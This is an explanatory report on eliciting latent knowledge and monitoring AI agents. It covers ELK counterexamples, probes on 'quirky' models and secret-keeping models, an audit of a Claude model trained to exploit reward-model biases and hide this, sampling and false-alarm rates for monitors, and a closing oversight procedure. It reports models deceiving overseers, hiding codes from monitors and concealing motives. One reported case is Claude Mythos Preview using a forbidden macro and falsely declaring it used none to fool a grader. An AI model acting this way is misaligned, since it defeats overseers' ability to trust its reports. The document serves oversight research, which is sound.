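John Wentworth's earlier essay *Alignment as Translation* argued that the detailed structure of a computer system does not match the structure of human concepts. People could teach the system by example, but nothing would make it fill the gaps between examples the way a person would. Other tools can reduce the amount of translation needed, but a newsletter summary of the essay describes making the first one as a chicken-and-egg problem.

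In the discussion that followed, one reader proposed making AI systems act slowly and giving people an undo button, which the reader guessed would eliminate about 95% of the problems. People could then use the resulting system to build a better translator, eliminate 99%, and continue from there. If something went wrong, they could switch the system off and start again.

Wentworth replied that most of the risk, and most of the economic value, lies in the last few per cent. Someone would still have to translate "reversible" into terms the system uses. A 95% accurate translator also doesn't provide the evidence needed to correct its remaining errors, so each round might improve it only from 95% to 96%. The reader accepted that the proposal didn't solve the chicken-and-egg problem, but thought that trying things and checking the results would supply that evidence.

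They disagree mainly about whether people would notice failures in time. An undo button is useful when a robot starts driving towards a shut door, but nobody would press it in the vault because the video looks fine. Limits on actions can therefore give people more time, but people can use that time only if they know what is happening.

### Better labels and consistency checks

One way to favour the faithful translator is to get correct labels for videos that fool most viewers. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person operate the vault, try to deceive the other viewers, and then label the video. This person knows which trick they used, so a translator that simulates an ordinary viewer will score worse.

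However, a translator could simulate an ideal viewer who checks for every known trick. This translator would match all the new labels and still miss a trick based on physics that nobody understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but a neural network may learn to exploit a regularity long before anyone can explain it.

Hard cases can still help tell the two translators apart. Suppose later evidence reveals the 20 mistakes among the 1,000 labels. An inspector who had kept those videos out of training could test both translators on them. The faithful translator would answer all 20 correctly, while a simulator of the original viewers would repeat all 20 mistakes. However, a perfect score would not rule out a simulator of better-informed viewers.

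Another approach looks for suspicious patterns across many answers. Suppose repeated access to one location in the vault's computer memory has a 49% chance of corrupting the camera so that the diamond appears safe. The network represents this, but people would put the chance at 1%. The vault also has a 1% chance of stopping the thief. Whenever the system uses this memory trick, the two translators report:

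| | Tampering | Diamond safe | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful translator | 49% | 1% | Independent |
| Human simulator | About 25% | About 25% | Almost never both |

The simulator reports what a person would believe after watching the videos. The diamond appears safe in about half of them, and a person would consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations, so the simulator reports each in about a quarter of cases. Either explanation is enough on its own, so it hardly ever reports both. If the two reports were independent, they would occur together in about 6% of cases. An inspector can look for this pattern without knowing what really happened in any single video.

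A bad translator might learn to adjust its answers until the pattern disappears. This takes extra computation, but if the network's model is large enough, it may take less than faithful translation. Christiano and colleagues admit that this counterexample is far from conclusive, and some consistency check might still make the faithful translator easier to learn.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest in early 2022 that attracted 197 proposals. Three of the ideas show how varied the counterexamples are:

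| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that change when the network's state changes but the video does not | The translator picks at random among the explanations that fit the video |
| Reward answers that help a second AI system perform a task | The translator hides a code in its wording, or in answers that people cannot check |
| Penalise large changes in the answers after small changes in the network's state | A small change can matter a great deal, as when a stored sentence gains the word "not" |

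The second counterexample resembles the hidden dots in CycleGAN's maps. The organisers still awarded prizes for some versions of the second and third ideas, because the counterexamples to those versions required additional pessimistic assumptions.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

Nobody can check a translator's answers about facts that people don't know, so researchers build models that give wrong answers to questions with known answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained each of eight models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, producing 96 models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. For example, when the prompt for an addition problem contains Bob, the model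 adds one to the first digit of the sum, so it accepts 12 + 25 = 47 and rejects 37.

The researchers then trained linear probes on activations from Alice's prompts. The model had learned to answer these prompts correctly, so a probe could learn to detect either the correct answer or the answer the model learned to give. Testing the probe on Bob's prompts shows which one it learned.

In the most demanding test, the probes learned from the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and had to answer the hardest quarter of Bob's. Their score is the chance of ranking a randomly chosen true statement above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best kind of probe scored 0.79. For comparison, a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers to Alice's questions scored 0.87 on her hard ones. The best probe therefore recovered about three quarters of the gap:

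$$\frac{0.79-0.53}{0.87-0.53} \approx 0.76,$$

or 75% before rounding. Without the jump from easy to hard questions, the figure was 89%.

Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes matched what the model was about to output instead. Mallen and colleagues recommend using the earliest layer where a probe's improvement over guessing is at least 95% of the best improvement at any layer. If guessing scores 0.5 and the best layer scores 0.90, that means the first layer to reach $0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.4 = 0.88$. An inspector can apply this rule using only trusted examples. However, the researchers proposed it partly because of the pattern in these models, so it needs testing on others.

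Another method only flags untrustworthy answers, by measuring how far the probes' outputs across all layers depart from their usual pattern on Alice's easy questions. The best versions scored 0.95 at distinguishing Bob's hard questions from Alice's. An overseer would then know that something was unusual, but not what the right answer was.

Methods that learn without labels did worse. One looks for a direction in the activations that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, which is its intended use. In one model, varying the wording of the prompts reduced the recovered share from 67% to about zero, while the best supervised probe fell only from 87% to 83%.

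These results are encouraging about the tie, because the probes mostly learned to track the truth when another rule fitted their training data equally well. They provide little evidence about the 20 wrong labels, because the probes were trained only on correct labels. Another limitation is that the competing rule tracked the model's own output, not a person's belief about the world.

### Models with planted secrets

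More recent experiments plant a secret instead of a mistake. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to hint at a secret word, like the models in the activation oracle tests. They recovered the word both by prompting the model and by examining its activations, including with sparse autoencoders.

A follow-up paper, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), studied three families of models that act on a secret but deny knowing it. One family wrote replies suited to a female user while denying knowing the user's gender. Another language model, acting as auditor, tried to guess each secret using various methods. In every setting, the most effective methods gave the secret-keeping model the beginning of a text to finish, and needed no access to its activations.

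This is good news for overseers on a small budget, but the result may depend on how the models learned to keep secrets. They had learned to deny the secret when asked directly, and a model that had also learned to conceal it when completing text might reveal much less.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the translator inside the inspected model by training a second persona that can draw directly on the model's internal states. It cites earlier findings that models explain their own computations better than other models do. This design may improve access to the information, but it doesn't by itself make training favour a faithful translator over one that repeats the overseer's beliefs. If the persona learns from answers that people have judged, it can learn to predict their judgements, just as an external translator can.

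*MechELK* (2026) combines sparse autoencoders, causal tests and changes to activations. It reports identifying hidden knowledge in 78.3% of the cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive. A figure like this needs a comparison with cases where the model doesn't know the answer. On yes/no questions that a model got wrong, a method that reversed every answer would always be right without finding any knowledge.

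### From a constructed model to an ordinary one

Researchers know the correct answer for a model they constructed, so a method's failures on it are especially informative. If the method cannot find a secret word they planted, an overseer has little reason to trust it to find secrets that a model learned without anyone intending it.

Success is weaker evidence, because constructed models are probably easier to read. Mallen and colleagues only slightly adjusted models that had already learned a great deal from ordinary text, so the correct answer may have remained in the middle layers, with Bob's mistake added on top. When the researchers let training change all the weights, the best probe's share of the gap fell from 76% to 69%. An ordinary model that learned a falsehood from the start might not represent the truth separately.

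The questions also used human concepts, such as sums and the locations of cities, so the experiments did not test a case like the Game of Life example, where the faithful translator becomes long because the network's concepts are far from human ones. A simple linear probe may work well on sums but fail on an unfamiliar concept that affects whether the diamond is safe.

With an ordinary model, an inspector who finds nothing usually can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the translator missed it. Disagreements between people and the translator are easier to use. Mallen and colleagues point out that a translator can help even if it is no more accurate than people, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose people and a translator each get 20 of 1,000 yes/no questions wrong, independently. On average, they would disagree on about 39 questions, which an inspector could investigate,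 and both be wrong on fewer than one. A human simulator would make the same 20 mistakes as people and never disagree with them, so perfect agreement gives an inspector no reason to be reassured.

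## What the overseer learns, and at what price

Fidelity tests measure how well a translation matches the agent, but an overseer also needs to know whether the translation leads to better decisions. Even a perfect translation doesn't help someone who would have made the same decision without it. Researchers can test this by comparing how inspectors do on the same task with and without the translation.

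### An audit with and without translators

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made this comparison on the model with a hidden motive mentioned earlier, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its motive was to get high scores from *reward models*, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training, even by exploiting flaws in their grading. Its training text included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it did.

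The auditor was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each run, it questioned the audited model, used the tools it was given, and wrote a report. To succeed, the report had to establish that the audited model knew it was exploiting documented biases of reward models. Reporting only an odd behavior, such as adding chocolate to an omelette recipe, did not count as success.

| Training data the auditor could search | Effect of natural language autoencoders | Effect of sparse autoencoders |
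|---|---|---|
| None | Success in 12–15% of runs, compared with under 3% without them | No reliable improvement |
| Only the early training text, including the Oxford documents | No improvement | No reliable improvement |
| All of it | Higher success rate | No reliable improvement |

The percentages come from Anthropic's summary, and the figure of under 3% includes auditors that had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders found features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the general idea of reward-model bias. In earlier work, sparse autoencoders had enabled auditors to succeed, but only when researchers trained the autoencoders on the documents about the Oxford study. This time, the researchers trained both kinds of autoencoder on general text.

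However, the natural language autoencoder started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights held information from those documents. Some of its descriptions may have drawn on that knowledge instead of the activation. This doesn't matter much to an auditor looking for any trace of the motive, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the descriptions were faithful.

The tool also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours auditors found. It mainly helped them connect a behaviour they had already noticed to its cause. When auditors could search the early training text, they often found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the descriptions were close to a distraction. Extra evidence can make an audit worse. Auditors with all the training data did worse than those with only the early text, because they expected the problem to come from later training and mostly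 searched there.

At a 12% success rate, ten independent audits would have about a 72% chance of producing at least one success ($1 - 0.88^{10}$). But most of the ten reports would miss the real cause, and the overseer would need some other way to pick out the right one. The researchers also knew from earlier work which layer represented reward-model bias, and an overseer of an unfamiliar model would not have that advantage.

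### What people learn from watching a plan

Studies with human inspectors are older and mostly concern simpler agents. *Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) tested a small robot that searched for people. Its reactive plan had six main priorities, including avoiding obstacles, detecting humans and sleeping to save battery.

In an online experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot. For 23 of them, the video also showed the top levels of the plan, with each part lighting up as the robot used it. Everyone then explained in their own words what the robot was doing and why. A researcher scored the explanations from 0 to 6 without knowing which video each person had seen. The average score was 1.86 without the plan and 3.39 with it. If the display made no difference, a gap this large would occur in fewer than one experiment in 100. A second experiment,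 with 55 adults who watched the real robot at a science centre, also found a clear improvement.

People were poor judges of how well they understood the robot. Those who saw the plan gave far more accurate explanations than those who didn't, but were only slightly more likely to say they understood the robot's objective (74% compared with 68%). An overseer should therefore test inspectors' understanding rather than ask them whether they understand. Viewers of the video were also more likely to say that the robot was "thinking" if they saw the plan (65% compared with 36%), so understanding a simple machine more accurately did not make it seem more mechanical to them.

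The display needs no explanation and takes little effort to read. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had a robot speak its plan aloud instead and found a comparable improvement in initial experiments. Both studies presented the plan that actually controlled the robot, so they show the value of a faithful translation but not whether observers would notice an unfaithful one.

### Longer explanations, new terms and missed mistakes

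In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied which features make an explanation hard to use. They wrote sets of rules about the food or medicine that suited imaginary aliens, so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether a change in circumstances would affect it. Adding newly defined concepts affected their performance more than repeating the same terms did.

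In an earlier version of the study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), each unit of extra length in an explanation added 3 to 4 seconds to response time, and each new concept added 5 to 8 seconds. People took 12 to 15 seconds longer when a concept had its own name and definition than when it was spelled out wherever it applied, and they liked the explanation less. These changes affected accuracy much less.

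New terms can make a logical formula much shorter, but these results suggest that the terms also slow readers down. An inspector who reads hundreds of reports in the same vocabulary may make up the lost time. Lage and colleagues did not test this, since they asked about a different alien in each question and discouraged people from carrying over what they had learned.

People may understand a model well and still fail to catch its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants were shown predictions from models that differed only in how many facts they used and whether people could see how they worked. People were better at predicting the output of a visible model that used few facts, but they were no better at following its advice when it would have helped. People who could see a model's workings were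 also worse at noticing and correcting its sizeable mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

For an overseer, this is the most worrying of the human studies, since catching serious mistakes is often the purpose of an inspection. An overseer can test for the same problem by inserting known errors into some of the cases under review and counting how many the inspectors catch with and without the translation.

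Translation can also teach people the agent's concepts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They then showed positions illustrating these concepts to four top grandmasters, who all got better at solving such positions. This suggests that people may be able to learn some of an agent's concepts from examples even in the hard case from the previous section, where those concepts are far from human ones. But four players are too few to show how often this works, and most overseers cannot call on the world's best experts in their agent's field.

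### How much of a transcript to read

Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million tokens, as noted earlier. Describing 50 random positions, as in the tests for evaluation awareness, takes only 25,000. But if a thought occupies a fraction $f$ of the positions, the chance that $n$ random readings include it is

$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

For a thought that occupies 1% of the transcript, 50 readings give a chance of $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. Rarer thoughts need many more readings:

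| Share of positions the thought occupies | Chance that 50 random readings include it | Readings needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% | 29 |
| 1% | 39% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2,995 |

At a minute and a half per description, a person would need about seven and a half hours to read 299 of them.

Evenly spaced positions work better than random ones if the thought occupies one unbroken stretch of tokens. For a stretch of 100 tokens, reading every 200th token also takes 50 readings but includes part of the thought half the time. Reading every 100th token always includes part of it and takes 100 readings instead of 299. Even spacing gives no such guarantee if the thought consists of scattered single tokens.

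Even when the sample includes the right position, the verbalizer may fail to mention the thought there. If it mentions the thought in only half of the places where it occurs, the chance of finding it with 50 random readings falls from 39% to 22%. Both problems probably affected the blackmail test described earlier. In some responses, the model wrote that it suspected the scenario was a test, yet the sampled descriptions showed awareness in fewer transcripts than the model's own text did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that they sampled 50 tokens from responses of several thousand, where the statement took up only a small part. But the descriptions of tokens right next to the statement did not mention a test either, so more readings alone would not have closed the gap.

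An inspector should read the agent's own text first. It may already contain the answer, and it can also show where to read activations, though this would have failed in the blackmail test. In the audit of the hidden motive, descriptions that mentioned reward-model bias appeared most often at the marker that opens the model's reply, so a single reading there could be more useful than many elsewhere. Earlier work on the same model had found relevant features at that marker, but other secrets may be easier to read at other positions.

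### When most alarms are false

When bad behaviour is rare, even a fairly accurate translation produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 sessions and behaves badly in 10 of them. The translation flags 80% of the bad sessions and 4% of the good ones. On average, it flags 8 bad sessions and $0.04 \times 990 = 39.6$ good ones, so the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{8}{8 + 39.6} \approx 17\%.$$

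If only one session in 1,000 were bad, 2% of flagged sessions would be bad. An overseer who knows only the 80% detection rate could badly overestimate the chance that a flagged session is bad.

Reading more of each session can make false alarms more common. Suppose the overseer flags a session if any of 50 descriptions looks bad. If errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 4% per session corresponds to one false alarm in about 1,200 descriptions. With 299 descriptions per session, the same rate per description would flag about 22% of the good sessions, or 215 of them. Even if the longer reading caught all ten bad sessions, only about 4% of the flags would be right. An overseer who reads more descriptions therefore needs a stricter rule for flagging, such as requiring the same claim at several neighbouring tokens.

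Only a test on whole sessions known to be good can directly measure how often such sessions raise false alarms. The automatic grader's accuracy on single descriptions is not enough to work out this rate. In the study of evaluation awareness, two researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. If the other 3% were all false alarms and such errors were spread evenly, 78% of transcripts with 50 descriptions would contain at least one. The grader flagged only 4% of ordinary coding sessions, so its false alarms must have been much rarer there.

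A second check with the same error rates would raise the share of correct flags from 17% to about 80%, because it would confirm 6.4 of the 8 bad sessions flagged by the first check and only 1.6 of the 39.6 good ones. This works only if the two checks make mistakes independently. If they make the same mistakes, the share stays at 17%. Asking a second language model to reread the same descriptions is therefore a weak check, since both models would see the same invented details. Even with independent mistakes, requiring both checks to flag a session would catch only 6.4 of the 10 bad sessions, down from 8 with the first check alone.

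Whether a flag justifies an action depends on how much harm the action would do if the flag were wrong. At the 17% stage, the overseer needlessly pauses about five sessions for each one they rightly pause. That may be reasonable if a bad session does more than five times as much harm as a needless pause. Such a flag would be a poor basis for permanently withdrawing the agent or announcing that it is deceptive.

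### Losses in a chain of translations

An overseer often sees only the last of several translations. A verbalizer describes activations, a second model summarises the descriptions, a third writes a report, and the overseer reads the report. If each of these four steps preserved 90% of the answers the overseer needed, and the losses were independent, only $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$ would remain.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, measured losses in much longer chains. They gave the language model Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word news article and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They then gave its message to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and so on for 100 relays. They tracked 26 facts and other details from the article. By the end, an average of 8.8 survived, and the text had shrunk to about 50 words.

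Most of the loss happened in the first 20 relays. Hedges were among the first things lost, and about half disappeared after a single relay. At that rate, only one hedge in eight would survive three relays, so even a short chain could turn "the budget is likely to increase" into an unqualified prediction. The name of the city always survived. When finally asked to present the text to a human reader, the model restored almost nothing, as the data-processing inequality would suggest.

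Another experiment used ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to extremely assertive. Their assertiveness scores initially ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a scale of 0 to 10, but after 100 relays all were close to 4.4. An overseer at the end of such a chain could hardly distinguish a well-supported claim from a guess, because both would be worded with about equal confidence.

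Readers noticed some of these losses but not others. People who read the original news article answered 81% of factual questions correctly, while those who read the relayed version answered 42% correctly and rated their text less informative. With the sweetener texts, however, people found the relayed versions more credible. The credibility rating for a tentative version rose from 3.78 to 4.42 on a seven-point scale, and readers also considered its level of confidence more appropriate.

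The last conversion can also change the tone. Ghafouri and Ferrara relayed anxious posts about changing jobs, and 96% still read as mainly anxious after 100 relays. After the model rewrote them for a human reader, 27% read as mainly anxious and 55% as mainly hopeful. A technical warning may not change in the same way, but an overseer would want to know if a model had made one sound more optimistic.

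These results come from one model and one instruction, and the chains relayed ordinary text rather than descriptions of activations. The instruction to share "the important parts" also encouraged omissions, so a chain told to preserve every claim might lose less. The chains lost information fastest at the start, so the results are still relevant to chains of three or four steps.

The best protection is to use fewer steps. If several are needed, ordinary software can copy the original quotations, the degree of certainty and a pointer to the source into fields that no language model rewrites. Writing the certainty into the text as a number is not a safe substitute, because percentages disappeared from the news article almost as quickly as hedges did.

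### Spending the budget

These results suggest an order in which to use the methods. Suppose an overseer has to check 1,000 sessions of 10,000 tokens each:

| What the verbalizer describes | Descriptions | Tokens of output |
|---|---|---|
| Every token of every session | 10 million | 5 billion |
| 50 positions in every session | 50,000 | 25 million |
| 50 positions in 48 flagged sessions | 2,400 | 1.2 million |

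The last row requires a less compute-intensive method to flag the sessions. Based on the figures given earlier, a linear probe can process all 10 million tokens with about a seventh of the computation that a 27-billion-parameter verbalizer needs to produce a single description.

A reasonable procedure is:

1. Run cheap checks on every session. These include probes for known risks, ordinary code that compares the agent's actions with its instructions, and a search of its written reasoning.
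2. Use verbalizers only on the flagged sessions, starting where the cheap checks found something. Use an activation oracle for a specific question and a natural language autoencoder otherwise.
3. Give some unflagged sessions the same detailed reading. The later steps cannot recover a bad session that the first step missed.
4. Treat whatever the descriptions suggest as a hypothesis, and test it with a method that does not depend on the same translator. The options include changing the agent's situation, searching its training data and examining what it produced.
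5. Choose an action that fits the evidence. A flag may justify a pause or a closer look, but a serious and lasting decision should wait for the independent test.

The third step is more useful for measuring the procedure than for catching individual bad sessions. If the first step misses 2 bad sessions among 952 unflagged ones, a random sample of 50 has only about a 10% chance of including either. Over many batches, though, the overseer can use these samples to estimate how many bad sessions the first step misses.

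The fourth step can be simple. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it had used none. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder suggested that the model was trying to mislead a grader. An inspector can confirm that the line is false by finding the macro in the script. That is enough to reject the work, but it doesn't show why the model added the line. An overseer who wants to retrain the model for deceiving graders needs a further test, such as the one suggested earlier of removing the grader.
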